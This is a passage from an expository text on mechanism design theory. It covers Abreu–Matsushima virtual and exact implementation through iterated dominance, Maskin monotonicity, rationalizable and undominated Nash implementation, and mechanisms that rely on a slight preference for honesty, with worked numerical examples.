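To guarantee this, the mechanism would have to let the low-cost seller trade with the low-value buyer at a price of at most 1/3, and the high-cost seller trade with the high-value buyer at a price of at least 2/3. Suppose the low-cost seller meets the high-value buyer. The seller has an undominated message at least as good as the high-cost seller's, which would earn at least 2/3. The buyer has one at least as good as the low-value buyer's, which would also earn at least 2/3. These gains add up to at least 4/3, but the trade is worth only 1. This meeting therefore rules out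 the mechanism, even though the designer assigns it probability zero.

### How many messages a designer may need

Even when a finite mechanism exists, it may need to be very large. Carroll proves that for any number M, there is a target for two players with two types each that a finite mechanism can implement, but every such mechanism gives each player at least M messages. A direct mechanism would give each player two messages.

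In Carroll's construction, each player has an even type and an odd type, and the messages are numbered from 1 to 2M. For the even type, every even message dominates the one before it. For the odd type, every odd message dominates the one before it, and message 1 dominates message 2M. The even type therefore uses only even messages and the odd type only odd ones. Unlike Jackson's endless chains, Carroll's form a loop, so every dominated message is dominated by an undominated one.

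Every pair of messages leads to a different outcome, and the target for each pair of types contains the outcomes of those types' own messages. No outcome is acceptable for both types of a player, so in any finite mechanism that implements the target, no message is undominated for both. For the odd type, each even-type message is dominated by some odd-type message, and the reverse holds for the even type. Because the number of messages is finite, following these relations from one message to the next eventually leads back to an earlier message, so every such mechanism contains a loop for each player.

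Carroll chose the preferences to make short loops impossible. Against any one message of the other player, the two types agree on how to rank all but one of the outcomes the loop can pass through. If the loop avoided that outcome, each step would be an improvement for both types, and a series of improvements cannot return to its starting point. The loop must therefore include that outcome, which changes with the other player's message. So each new message for one player requires a new one for the other, until both have at least M messages.

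The theorem holds for weak and full implementation, and for weak and strict dominance. It also confirms that weak implementation in undominated strategies can achieve targets that dominant strategies cannot. If one of Carroll's targets contained a strategy-proof function, that function's direct mechanism would weakly implement the target with two messages per player.

Large mechanisms are unnecessary in some cases. Carroll shows that if only one player has more than one type, one message per type is always enough for weak implementation. If the numbers of players and acceptable outcomes are fixed, the number of messages needed is limited, because the players can rank those outcomes in only finitely many ways. In settings with more structure, such as Yamashita's auctions, simple mechanisms may be optimal.

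## Reaching an outcome through repeated deletion

If players discard dominated messages only once, no bounded mechanism implements the energy authority's target. The designer can do much more if the players know one another's preferences and work out which messages the others will avoid. Abreu and Matsushima (1992) proved in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* that with three or more players, finite mechanisms can then implement almost any social choice function with probability as close to one as the designer likes. They use iterated deletion of strictly dominated messages, so the order of deletion does not matter.

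### The red–blue game

A two-player game shows how the method works. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, used a similar game to question whether players would reason as far as the method requires. The payoffs here come from Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 480, 480 | 0, 0 |
| **Blue** | 0, 0 | 240, 240 |

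Both players choosing red is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing blue. The designer wants both to choose blue, although both players do better with red. A fine for choosing red would have to exceed 480 to make blue dominant, because a player who chooses blue against red gives up 480. Suppose the designer can fine each player at most 90. If both choose red, each then gets 390 and would get nothing by switching alone.

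The designer therefore splits the game into T pieces. Each player submits a sequence of T choices without seeing the other's. For each position in the sequences, the designer compares the two choices and pays 1/T of the amounts in the table. The designer also charges a fine F to the player whose first red comes earlier, or to both players if their first reds come at the same position.

If F is greater than 480/T, only the all-blue sequence survives iterated strict deletion. This follows from comparing a sequence that starts with red to the otherwise identical sequence that starts with blue.

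- If the other player starts with red, starting with red earns 480/T and costs F. Starting with blue earns nothing in the first position but avoids the fine, because the other player is now the only one to choose red first. Blue is better because F exceeds 480/T.
- If the other player starts with blue, starting with red earns nothing and costs F. Starting with blue earns 240/T and costs F at most.

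Every sequence that starts with red is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players have deleted these sequences, red can appear no earlier than the second position, and the same comparison rules it out there. After T rounds, only the all-blue sequence is left.

With a fine of 90 and six pieces, a red pair pays 80 per position. The table shows how much the first choice adds to a player's payoff, including the fine.

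| Other player's first choice | Start with red | Start with blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 − 90 = −10 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 − 90 = −90 | at least 40 − 90 = −50 |

Six pieces are therefore enough. With five pieces, a red pair pays 96 per position, so matching the other player's red earns 96 − 90 = 6 after the fine, instead of 0. Each sequence is then the best reply to itself, because a player can avoid the fine only by giving up 96. So the players cannot delete any of the 32 sequences, and it is still an equilibrium for both to choose red throughout.

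Each round of deletion settles only one position. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, point out that any sequence starting with blue is the best reply to the same sequence starting with red, so the first round cannot delete any sequence that starts with blue. With six positions, the number of sequences falls from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Players who stop after one round may still choose red in the other five positions.

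A small fine is enough because a player can escape all of it by moving their first red one position later, which means losing the payoff from only one piece of the game. Dividing the game into more pieces reduces that loss without changing the fine. A fine of 1 works with 481 pieces, but the players then need 481 rounds of deletion. No one chooses red, so no one pays the fine, and each player receives 240.

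The red–blue game also shows how the method differs from k-implementation. Since both choosing blue is an equilibrium, a party that can only make payments could also bring it about without paying anything. But it would have to credibly promise at least 480 to a player who chooses blue while the other chooses red. Splitting the game instead relies on a small fine and many rounds of reasoning by the players.

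Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, turned the method into a game in which players move in turn and see all earlier choices. In the red–blue version, the fine falls on whoever chooses red last. If Player 1's final choice is red, Player 2, who moves last, gives up 480/T by choosing blue but leaves Player 1 with the fine. If Player 1's final choice is blue, Player 2 earns more by also choosing blue. Player 1 can foresee this, so by backward induction both players choose blue throughout.

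### Replacing colours with reports

In the red–blue game, the designer knows which outcome is right. Usually the right outcome depends on the type profile, which only the players know, so the designer needs a reliable report of it to use in place of blue. Abreu and Matsushima build this reference report from what each player says about their own preferences. With a small probability, that statement alone decides the outcome, and the designer chooses the possible outcomes so that each player does strictly best by telling the truth.

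Each player also reports the whole type profile many times, and the designer draws one position in this sequence of reports at random to determine the outcome. The first players to depart from the reference report pay a small fine.

In the energy example, the authority has the same target as before, except that it picks only oil when Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, the one case with two acceptable fuels. A player's payoff is 3 for their favourite fuel, 2 for the second, 1 for the third and 0 for the last. Fines are in the same units.

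Alice and Bob each send one message, which reports their own type once and the type profile 200 times. The authority then proceeds as follows.

- With probability 1%, it uses only Alice's report of her own type and chooses oil if she says she is impatient and nuclear power if she says she is patient.
- With probability 1%, it uses only Bob's report of his own type and chooses nuclear power if he says he is impatient and gas if he says he is patient.
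- With probability 98%, it draws one of the 200 positions. If Alice and Bob reported the same profile there, it chooses the target fuel for that profile. Otherwise it chooses coal.

The reference report combines Alice's and Bob's reports of their own types. The authority finds the first position where any player's report differs from the reference report, and charges a fine of 0.01 to each player whose report differs there.

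An impatient Alice gets 2 from oil and 0 from nuclear power, and a patient Alice gets 3 from nuclear power and 0 from oil. A false report of her own type therefore loses her at least 1% of 2, or 0.02, and can reduce her fine by at most 0.01. It does not affect the fuel in any other way, so honesty strictly dominates it. The same holds for Bob, so the reference report is true.

Suppose Alice plans to report a false profile in the first position. If Bob's report there is also false, switching to the truth gives her coal instead of, at best, her favourite fuel. She loses at most 2 × 0.98/200 = 0.0098, which is less than the 0.01 fine she avoids. If Bob's report is true, switching to the truth replaces coal with the target fuel, which she prefers, so she gains at least 0.98/200 = 0.0049 and pays no more in fines. False reports in the first position are therefore strictly dominated for Alice,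 and by the same argument for Bob.

Once the first position is settled, the same reasoning applies to the second, then to each later position in turn. After 201 rounds, only honest reports remain.

| Alice | Bob | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| impatient | impatient | oil | oil 99%, nuclear 1% |
| patient | patient | gas | gas 99%, nuclear 1% |
| patient | impatient | nuclear | nuclear 100% |
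| impatient | patient | oil | oil 99%, gas 1% |

To cut the error to a tenth, the authority must use its own-type lotteries a tenth as often. It must then shrink the fine by the same factor and have Alice and Bob report the profile about 2,000 times.

### Two players and more than two

The mechanism works with only two players because disagreement leads to coal. Every type ranks coal third, while the target fuel is always in both players' top two, so neither Alice nor Bob gains by causing a disagreement. If disagreement led instead to a fuel that Alice preferred to the target, she could lie in all 200 positions, pay 0.01 once, and get that fuel 98% of the time.

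With three or more players, the designer doesn't need such an outcome, because the designer can follow any profile that all players but one report, so a lone liar cannot change the result. A small charge for each false report then makes the truth strictly better when everyone else is honest. When others lie as well, the fine outweighs the gain from one position, as before. The fine and the small charges together must be less than the loss from falsely reporting one's own type.

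Abreu and Matsushima's theorem applies when there are at least three players and finitely many possible preference profiles. Under very weak restrictions on those preferences, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any social choice function in iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. The function's outcomes may be lotteries. The theorem does not require money, because the designer can fine a player by making the final lottery slightly worse for them. Jain and Lombardi (2018) modify the mechanism to cover social choice correspondences.

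The same mechanisms therefore also work in Nash equilibrium, including equilibria in mixed strategies. Abreu and Matsushima contrast this result with earlier work that relied on modulo games and arbitrarily excluded mixed strategies.

With two players, some targets cannot be achieved even approximately. Suppose two heirs claim a ring and both know whose it is. The possible outcomes are that the first heir gets it, that the second does, or that they share it. Both always want the ring, but the rightful owner minds sharing more. Suppose a finite mechanism gives the ring to its owner with probability close to one, and each heir sends the message they would send if the ring were theirs. If the ring belongs to the second heir, the first is deviating, so the outcome must be almost as bad for the first heir as losing the ring. If it belongs to the first heir, the second is deviating, so the outcome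 must be almost as bad for the second. No outcome can meet both conditions, because at least one heir always gets to use the ring.

The designer could avoid the problem by threatening to sell the ring and give the money away, or by fining both heirs. Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, also had to treat the two-player case separately and add a condition of this kind.

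### Why the result is virtual

A function f is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, some exactly implementable function gives each outcome a probability within ε of its probability under f. The energy mechanism exactly implements the results in the last column of its table, which differ from the target by at most one percentage point.

The authority cannot simply drop the two 1% lotteries. Without them, if Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, both could report throughout that Alice is patient. They would get gas instead of oil and pay no fine, and neither could gain by changing only their own message.

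If a finite mechanism exactly implements a social choice function f by iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, it has a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the target outcome. So no finite mechanism can implement f this way unless f satisfies Maskin monotonicity, which Maskin showed to be necessary for Nash implementation. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition to mean that if f selects a in one state and something else in another, some player has an alternative x that they like no better than a in the first state but strictly better than a in the second.

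The energy function violates this condition. It selects gas when both players are patient. If Alice becomes impatient while Bob's preferences stay the same, gas becomes her favourite fuel, so any equilibrium that gave gas before remains an equilibrium, but the target is now oil. If the authority picked gas instead of oil at this profile, the same problem would arise when both players were impatient and Bob became patient.

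Small lotteries get round this because a player who gets their favourite fuel almost all the time can still be made better off. A patient Alice likes a 1% chance of nuclear power, while an impatient Alice would rather have a 1% chance of oil. The impatient Alice would therefore change the report of her own type, so the old messages are no longer an equilibrium. According to *Implementation, Verification, and Detection* (Matsushima, 2015), any function that gives every outcome a positive probability satisfies Maskin monotonicity. *Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) switches to iterated weak deletion and small fines to get the target outcome itself.

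### What the construction needs

The designer can get honest reports about a player's own preferences only if different types have different preferences over lotteries and no type is indifferent between all outcomes. Two types can still rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose both prefer a to b and b to c, but the first values b almost as much as a, while the second values b only a little more than c. Given a choice between b and a coin toss between a and c, the first type takes b and the second takes the coin toss.

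The same idea works for any finite number of types. Among all lotteries within a small fixed distance of the one that makes every outcome equally likely, a player who maximises expected utility has exactly one favourite, which lies in the direction in which their expected payoff rises fastest. Types with different preferences have different favourites, so the designer can assign each type its own. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* uses these "dictator lotteries" in a different mechanism.

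The proof assumes that changing one of 200 reports changes a player's payoff by 1/200 of the difference between two outcomes. This is true under expected utility but could fail for someone who cares much more about moving from a 99.5% chance to certainty than about any other half-point increase. Matsushima argues that critics have overstated this weakness. The mechanism only requires preferences to be approximately linear over small changes in probability, and a designer can make each position's share as small as necessary.

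**Carrying out the lottery.** When Alice and Bob are both impatient, the authority learns from their reports that oil is right, but the lottery still requires it to choose nuclear power, which Alice ranks last, 1% of the time. If the players expect the authority to choose oil anyway, they no longer have a reason to report their own types honestly, and all the later rounds of deletion depend on those reports.

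Alice and Bob must know each other's preferences, and their knowledge of each other's rationality must extend through 201 rounds. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiments, most players stopped after a few rounds. The dominance is also slight. When Bob lies too, the fine exceeds the possible gain by only 0.0002, so a small error about payoffs could make Alice keep a message she should delete. With 400 positions instead of 200, the margin would rise to about 0.005, but the players would need twice as many rounds.

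The mechanism is finite, but each player can choose from more than 10^120 messages. Some settings require neither such long messages nor such long reasoning. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, found conditions under which two rounds of strict deletion are enough and the number of messages stays the same as the approximation gets closer.

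### When players do not know one another's types

Abreu and Matsushima also studied players who know only their own type and have beliefs about the others' types. These players cannot report the whole profile, so each repeatedly reports their own type. *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) describes the two conditions the target must satisfy.

One condition is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires that honesty is best for each type on average if everyone else is honest. Accepting a small error does not weaken this condition, because if functions arbitrarily close to f satisfy it, f does too.

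The other condition is measurability. To check it, the designer first groups a player's types that have the same preferences over fixed lotteries, given their beliefs. The designer then splits these groups by preferences over lotteries that depend on which group the other players' types belong to, and repeats this until no group splits. The function must treat types that remain in the same group identically.

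*A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Kunimoto and Serrano, 2010) uses an example from earlier work to show how measurability can fail. Three people each receive a signal, A or B, and each signal is independently B with probability 99%. All three get 1 if the outcome, a or b, matches the majority of signals, and 0 otherwise. Someone with signal A believes b matches the majority with probability 98.01%, and someone with signal B believes so with probability 99.99%. Both prefer whichever lottery gives b the higher chance, so the procedure never separates them, and only functions that ignore the signals are measurable.

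Adding an outcome c that is worth 0 to everyone separates the types. Each person can then choose between a for certain and a lottery that gives b with a 1% chance and c otherwise. With signal A, a is worth 0.0199 and the lottery 0.0098, so the person chooses a. With signal B, a is worth 0.0001 and the lottery about 0.01, so the person chooses the lottery. Every function is now measurable.

Even so, the repeated-report mechanism cannot implement every incentive-compatible function here. Abreu and Matsushima's proof also assumes that, for each player and state, there are two lotteries that the player ranks strictly and that everyone else ranks the opposite way or is indifferent between. The designer can then fine one player without hurting the others. Kunimoto and Serrano showed that this assumption cannot simply be dropped.

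Restricted deception-proofness applies when the players' preferences coincide. A deception is a plan that assigns each type a type to report. The condition requires that no deception, even one that all the players carry out together, gives any type a better result than honesty. Incentive compatibility rules out only the gains from lying while everyone else is honest.

Kunimoto and Serrano apply the condition to the following function for the three people with signals. If at most one signal is A, the function selects b with probability 0.9 and a with probability 0.1. If two are A, the probabilities switch. If all three are A, the function selects b, which is the wrong outcome.

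| Own signal | Everyone honest | This person lies alone | Everyone reports A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8999 | 0.8842 | 0.9801 |
| B | 0.9000 | 0.8841 | 0.9999 |

Nobody gains by being the only one to lie. But if all three always report A, the function always selects b, which is right more often than the outcome of honest reports.

No finite mechanism can prevent this. Because the players have the same payoff, some plan of messages gives them the highest expected payoff the mechanism allows. Each player's part in that plan is a best reply to the other parts, so strict deletion cannot remove it in the first round or, by the same argument, in any later round. If the mechanism implements f, the plan must lead to f. But the players could also produce the result of any deception by having each type send the message the plan assigns to the type it imitates, so no deception can be better for them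 than f. Allowing a small error doesn't help the designer, since the gap between 0.90 and 0.98 is much larger than the error.

Small fines solve the problem if each player cares about their own money, because the players' preferences are then no longer identical. Without money, any outcome that punishes one of the three players punishes all of them.

The same argument limits the theorem for players who know one another's types. Suppose everybody prefers a to b in one state and b to a in another, and the designer wants to give them the outcome they like less in each state. A finite mechanism would have to make both outcomes available, and the messages that lead to the one they prefer would survive deletion. The domain restrictions in Abreu and Matsushima's theorem must therefore exclude such cases.

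Other solution concepts can sometimes implement social choice functions that iterated strict deletion cannot. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, gives an example of functions that are exactly implementable in Bayesian equilibrium but not even virtually implementable by iterated strict deletion.

### When the designer does not know the players' beliefs

The measurability procedure uses the players' beliefs, which the designer may not know. Bergemann and Morris therefore look for a single mechanism that works whatever the players believe about one another. Each player must then do best by being honest when the others are honest, whatever the others' types are. The mechanism must also separate, under all possible beliefs, the types that the function treats differently.

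They illustrate this with a good whose value to a bidder is the bidder's own type, between 0 and 1, plus γ times the sum of the other bidders' types. With n bidders, the designer can separate all types if the absolute value of γ is below 1/(n − 1), and otherwise cannot separate any.

To see why, take three bidders, a positive γ, and a range of possible types from low to high. The lowest type values the good most when both others have the highest type, and the highest type values it least when both others have the lowest. The first value can equal or exceed the second only if 2γ times the width of the range is at least the width, so γ must be at least 1/2. If γ is below 1/2, the highest type always values the good more than the lowest, so the designer can tell them apart and then repeat the comparison on smaller ranges. If γ is 1/2 or more, a low type who expects the others to have high types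 can always behave like a high type who expects them to have low ones.

Bergemann and Morris also need to assume that the designer can punish each player separately. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013), in *Robust virtual implementation*, study the intermediate case in which the designer has partial knowledge of the players' beliefs.

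## Getting the exact outcome instead of a near one

The energy authority's mechanism could get arbitrarily close to its target but could not reach it, because the target violates Maskin monotonicity. To implement a target exactly, designers must therefore limit themselves to fewer targets, rely on a stronger assumption than strict dominance, or assume that players care about something besides the outcome.

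### Maskin monotonicity

A Maskin monotonic function that selects a in one state can select something else in another only if at least one player ranks some alternative above a in the second state but not in the first.

Suppose an item is worth nothing to its seller and either 10 or 7 to a buyer. Both know the buyer's value, but the arbitrator who sets the terms does not. The arbitrator wants a price of 8 if that value is 10, and a price of 6 if it is 7.

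| Outcome | Buyer's gain if worth 10 | Buyer's gain if worth 7 | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Sale at 8 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the value rises from 7 to 10, a sale at 6 does not fall in either party's ranking, because it remains the buyer's favourite outcome and the seller's ranking stays the same. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires the price to stay at 6, and the arbitrator's target violates it. If the arbitrator instead wanted a sale at 8 when the item is worth 10 and no sale when it is worth 7, the target would be monotonic, because the buyer prefers that sale to no sale only when the item is worth 10.

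No mechanism can implement the arbitrator's original target in Nash equilibrium, because any equilibrium that leads to a sale at a price of 6 when the item is worth 7 is still an equilibrium when the item is worth 10.

Voting rules often violate monotonicity. Suppose three voters rank a first, two rank b first, and two rank c first, b second and a last. Under plurality voting, a wins. If the last two voters move b above c, b wins with four votes, although a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom report that when voters may have any strict ranking and at least three outcomes can win, only dictatorial functions are monotonic.

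Monotonicity is much easier to satisfy in markets for divisible goods. If the buyer in the example could buy more than one unit, the arbitrator could offer 1.1 units for 6.80 as an alternative to one unit for 6. A buyer who values a unit at 10 would gain 4.2 instead of 4 and take the offer, while a buyer who values it at 7 would gain 0.9 instead of 1 and refuse. The price could then depend on the buyer's value without violating monotonicity.

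### Keeping strict dominance

A designer who gives up non-monotonic targets can keep using iterated strict deletion. Economists usually study this case through rationalizable strategies, which are best replies to some belief about opponents who also use rationalizable strategies. In a finite game, these are exactly the strategies that survive iterated strict deletion when mixed strategies can dominate.

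Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux proved in *Rationalizable implementation* that a target must then satisfy a strict version of the condition. Some player must rank an alternative strictly below a in the first state and strictly above a in the second. To see why, suppose all rationalizable messages lead to a in the first state. A message that did as well as these against some belief about the others' rationalizable messages would also be rationalizable, so it would have to lead to a. Every message that might lead elsewhere must therefore do strictly worse. If nothing strictly worse than a becomes strictly better in the second state, nobody gains from such a message there either. The same messages are then rationalizable in both states, so the target must be a in both.

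The strict version adds little when players care about money. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, observe that a designer can make any weak reversal strict by taking a small amount of money from the player concerned.

Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, explains how Bergemann and colleagues' mechanism works. Three or more players report the state.

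- If they all report the same state, the designer chooses the target outcome for it.
- If one player disagrees, that player may choose any outcome they would like no better than the target if the others' report were true. A player gains by this only if the others are lying, so the designer can treat the objection as credible.
- If the players disagree in any other way, the one who names the highest whole number chooses the outcome.

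The designer also lets the player who chooses name a number n, so that no disagreement survives deletion. The player gets their choice with probability (n − 1)/n and a less attractive outcome otherwise. A higher n is always better, so no such message is a best reply. Jackson called this kind of endless chain tail-chasing. The designer has kept strict dominance, but only by using an infinite mechanism.

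Bergemann and colleagues proved that strict monotonicity is sufficient if the function also selects a different outcome in every state and never selects any player's worst outcome. Xiong found the necessary and sufficient condition without either assumption. A player already getting their worst outcome cannot lose by objecting, so the designer has to ignore that player in that state without knowing which state it is. Xiong's mechanism uses the other players' reports to decide whom to ignore. In an example with four players, the designer ignores player 4 if the other three report the first state, and player 3 if the other three report the second state.

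### Weak dominance with small fines

The arbitrator can reach the non-monotonic target if the players avoid weakly dominated strategies. In the mechanism, the seller asks for 6 or 8, and the buyer simultaneously says whether they would pay 8. Chung and Ely study this mechanism with abstract outcomes, in an example from Jackson and Sanjay Srivastava.

| | Buyer would refuse 8 | Buyer would accept 8 |
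|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks 6** | sale at 6 | sale at 6 |
| **Seller asks 8** | no sale | sale at 8 |

If the item is worth 10, accepting a price of 8 weakly dominates refusing it, because the buyer prefers paying 8 to no sale. Once we delete refusing, the seller asks for 8. If the item is worth 7, refusing weakly dominates accepting, so the seller asks for 6. The arbitrator gets the right price in both cases. When the item is worth 10, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the seller asks for 6 and the buyer would refuse 8, but deletion rules it out because refusing is weakly dominated.

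In *Exact Implementation*, Abreu and Matsushima extended this to every social choice function when there are three or more players who know one another's preferences. Their mechanisms are finite, use lotteries and arbitrarily small fines, and work regardless of the order in which weakly dominated strategies are deleted.

The mechanism for virtual implementation sometimes used a player's report of their own type to decide the outcome, even when everyone was honest. For exact implementation, the designer can use the report this way only when the players disagree. A player who expects agreement then loses nothing by lying about their own type, so honesty is only weakly dominant. The designer must also make sure that honesty about one's own type never leads to a fine, since a consistent lie could otherwise be cheaper than the truth.

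The energy authority can use this idea with only two players, because coal serves as a punishment for disagreement. Its target is again the one that selects oil when Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Alice and Bob each state their own type, the other's type, and then the whole type profile 50 times. The authority applies these rules:

- It draws one of the 50 positions and chooses the target fuel for the profile reported there, or coal if the two reports differ.
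- If the two lists of 50 reports differ anywhere, it instead lets Alice's statement of her own type decide the fuel with probability 0.01%, and Bob's with probability 0.01%. As before, Alice's statement leads to oil or nuclear power and Bob's to nuclear power or gas.
- Anyone whose statement of the other's type contradicts what the other said about themselves pays 0.01.
- Alice's standard is what Bob said about both types. She pays 0.05 if her list departs from this standard, unless Bob's own list departs from it at an earlier position. The same rule applies to Bob, whose standard is what Alice said about both types.

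Alice's statement of her own type never affects her fines. It affects the fuel only if the lists differ, and honesty is then strictly better for her, so lying about her own type is weakly dominated. Once Alice and Bob are both honest about their own types, misstating the other's type costs 0.01 and gains nothing, so it is strictly dominated.

Both lists are now judged against a true standard, and strict deletion removes false reports one position at a time, as in the virtual mechanism. By matching the other's false report, a player can gain at most 2/50 = 0.04 from the position itself plus 0.0006 from keeping the rare lotteries out of play, which is less than the fine of 0.05.

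After at most 52 rounds, only honest messages remain. The two lists match, so the authority chooses the target fuel with certainty and nobody pays a fine. Unlike in the virtual mechanism, the fine doesn't have to be smaller than the loss from a lottery, so the authority can raise the fine and use shorter lists. With a fine of 0.5, lists of five positions are enough.

### Why the order does not matter here

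The result of deleting weakly dominated strategies can depend on the order because one deletion may remove the only reason for another. In this mechanism, Alice has a reason to report her own type honestly because Bob's list may differ from hers. If all but one of Bob's lists were deleted first, Alice's lie might survive.

This cannot happen in any order of deletion, because neither player ever deletes the fully honest message. When Bob is honest, the only other message that does as well for Alice is one that differs in her own type, and it never does better than honesty. Bob's true list therefore always remains.

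Suppose deletion has stopped and Alice still has a message that lies about her own type. The honest version of that message does at least as well, so the lie can survive only if every list Bob still has matches the list in Alice's message. Since Bob's true list remains, it must be the only one. But the true list is not Bob's best reply to Alice's lie. Both that list and hers contradict what she said about herself from the first position on, so he would pay a fine of 0.05. He could avoid the fine, at a cost of at most 0.0406, by replacing the first report in his list with what she said about both types, so that her list departed from the standard before his. Deletion in a finite game always leaves a best reply or something just as good, so Bob must still have another list, which is a contradiction.

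Every order of deletion therefore removes Alice's and Bob's lies about their own types. The remaining deletions use strict dominance, so their order does not matter.

### An objection that remains in every order

Order independence does not remove every difficulty with weak dominance. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, ask whether players who know which strategies survive deletion would still have a reason to play them. They call the surviving strategy profile consistent if each player's strategy is the only undominated one when the others are certain to play theirs.

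The sale mechanism fails this test when the item is worth 7. Deletion predicts that the seller asks for 6 and the buyer would refuse 8. But a buyer who is certain that the seller will ask for 6 does equally well by saying they would accept 8. If the seller expects this, they will ask for 8.

Kartik and colleagues show that every such mechanism has this problem if its target is far enough from being monotonic. If the surviving honest profile were consistent in every state, it would always be a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone. Antonio Cabrales and Roberto Serrano proved that targets implementable in strict Nash equilibrium must satisfy a slight variation of Maskin monotonicity. Abreu and Matsushima's exact mechanisms therefore have the problem whenever the target violates that condition.

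### Undominated Nash equilibrium

An undominated Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Players must still correctly predict what the others will do, but they need not delete strategies in rounds. In the sale, when the item's value rises from 7 to 10, it remains an equilibrium for the seller to ask for 6 and the buyer to refuse 8, but refusing 8 becomes weakly dominated. Because a change in value can make a strategy dominated, designers can reach targets with undominated Nash equilibrium that they cannot reach with ordinary Nash equilibrium.

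Palfrey and Srivastava proved in 1991 that this works for almost any correspondence with three or more players. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that two conditions are sufficient. The first is that whenever the acceptable set changes between two states, some player who is not indifferent between all outcomes must rank at least one pair of outcomes differently. Neither outcome in the pair needs to be acceptable. The second, called no veto power, is that an outcome must be acceptable whenever all players but one rank it first.

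Their mechanism is not bounded. Each player states their own preferences twice and names a number. The designer uses one of the two statements to choose between two outcomes for the player. A higher number makes it more likely that the designer uses the statement on which the player has no reason to lie. A player who lied in the other statement can therefore always improve their message by naming a higher number, and there is no highest number.

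Jackson (1990), in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms*, gave conditions for avoiding such chains. The 1994 journal article is by Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava. Maskin and Sjostrom describe the article's mechanism for two consumers dividing a stock of goods, where the target never leaves either consumer with nothing. Each consumer reports either both consumers' preferences or two possible divisions of the goods.

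- If both report preferences, a consumer gets nothing unless their report about the other matches the other's report about themselves. If it does match, they get the share that the target assigns them under the other's report.
- If only one reports preferences, that consumer gets whichever of the two proposed shares their stated preferences rank higher. The other gets nothing.
- If both report divisions, both get nothing.

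Reporting divisions always leaves a consumer with nothing, so it is weakly dominated. A consumer's report about their own preferences affects their share only when the other consumer reports divisions, and in that case telling the truth is better. Therefore, in an undominated equilibrium, both consumers tell the truth about themselves, match each other's reports, and receive the target shares.

The mechanism's weakness is that each consumer is honest only because the other might report divisions, which the other has no reason to do. If both first delete the messages that report divisions, lying about their own preferences is no longer dominated, and they may agree on a false report. The mechanism therefore works under iterated weak deletion if players delete all dominated messages together, but it can fail in other orders. Tomas Sjöström's 1994 mechanism for three or more players removes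 this weakness, since its only dominated messages are lies about oneself. Kartik and colleagues object that it still depends on the order of deletion, because players gain from honesty only if other players may also use dominated messages.

### A slight preference for honesty

All these mechanisms fail if the target depends on something that does not affect anyone's preferences. Suppose a court wants a defendant to compensate a plaintiff for damage, which is either 40 or 100. Both parties know the amount, but in either case the plaintiff wants more and the defendant wants to pay less. If players care only about outcomes, no assumption about how they reason implies that they will behave differently in the two cases.

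Kartik and colleagues solve the problem by assuming that one player slightly prefers to tell the truth when lying does not change their outcome. In their mechanism, the court asks both parties for the amount. The defendant pays their own reported amount, plus a fine of, say, 70 to the court if the plaintiff reported a different amount.

| Damage is 100 | Plaintiff reports 100 | Plaintiff reports 40 |
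|---|---|---|
| **Defendant reports 100** | pays 100 | pays 170 |
| **Defendant reports 40** | pays 110 | pays 40 |

The plaintiff's report never changes what the plaintiff receives, so even a tiny preference for honesty makes telling the truth strictly dominant. Once the defendant works this out, honesty is strictly better for them too, since they pay 100 instead of 110. If the damage is 40, the plaintiff reports 40 and the defendant pays 40 instead of 170. Two rounds of strict deletion are enough, and the defendant only needs to know that the plaintiff avoids strictly dominated strategies.

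The general theorem covers any social choice function with two or more players. It requires what Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment, an outcome that is worse for one player but leaves the honest player indifferent. Large fines meet this condition, as do economies in which the designer can take away one person's goods without affecting another's.

The fine must exceed everything the defendant could gain by lying, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's fines can be tiny. The mechanism also depends heavily on the plaintiff's slight preference. If the damage is 40 but the defendant is sure the plaintiff will claim 100, the defendant pays 100. A plaintiff who can commit to a false claim in advance would therefore gain 60. The plaintiff must also not want the defendant to be fined.

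Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, an earlier version of the paper, show why strict dominance is valuable here. In their example, three players who all slightly prefer honesty each report one of three states. The designer follows any two matching reports and fines everyone heavily if all three differ. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for everyone to report honestly. But if the first state is true and all the players are indifferent between the targets for the second and third, there is also an equilibrium in which one player reports the second state and the others each toss a coin between the second and third. No player switches to the truth because doing so would risk three different reports and the heavy fine.

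In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux study the broader case in which players can submit evidence that is costly to fake. They find that a small preference for honesty removes the restriction that monotonicity places on Nash implementation.

### Small doubts about the state

The strongest case against weak dominance concerns players who are almost certain of the state. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 99% chance that the item is worth 10 to them and a 1% chance that it is worth 7, while the seller knows the true value. The buyer may fear that the seller will ask for 8 only when the item is worth 7. Accepting 8 would then lose the buyer 1, so refusing is better.

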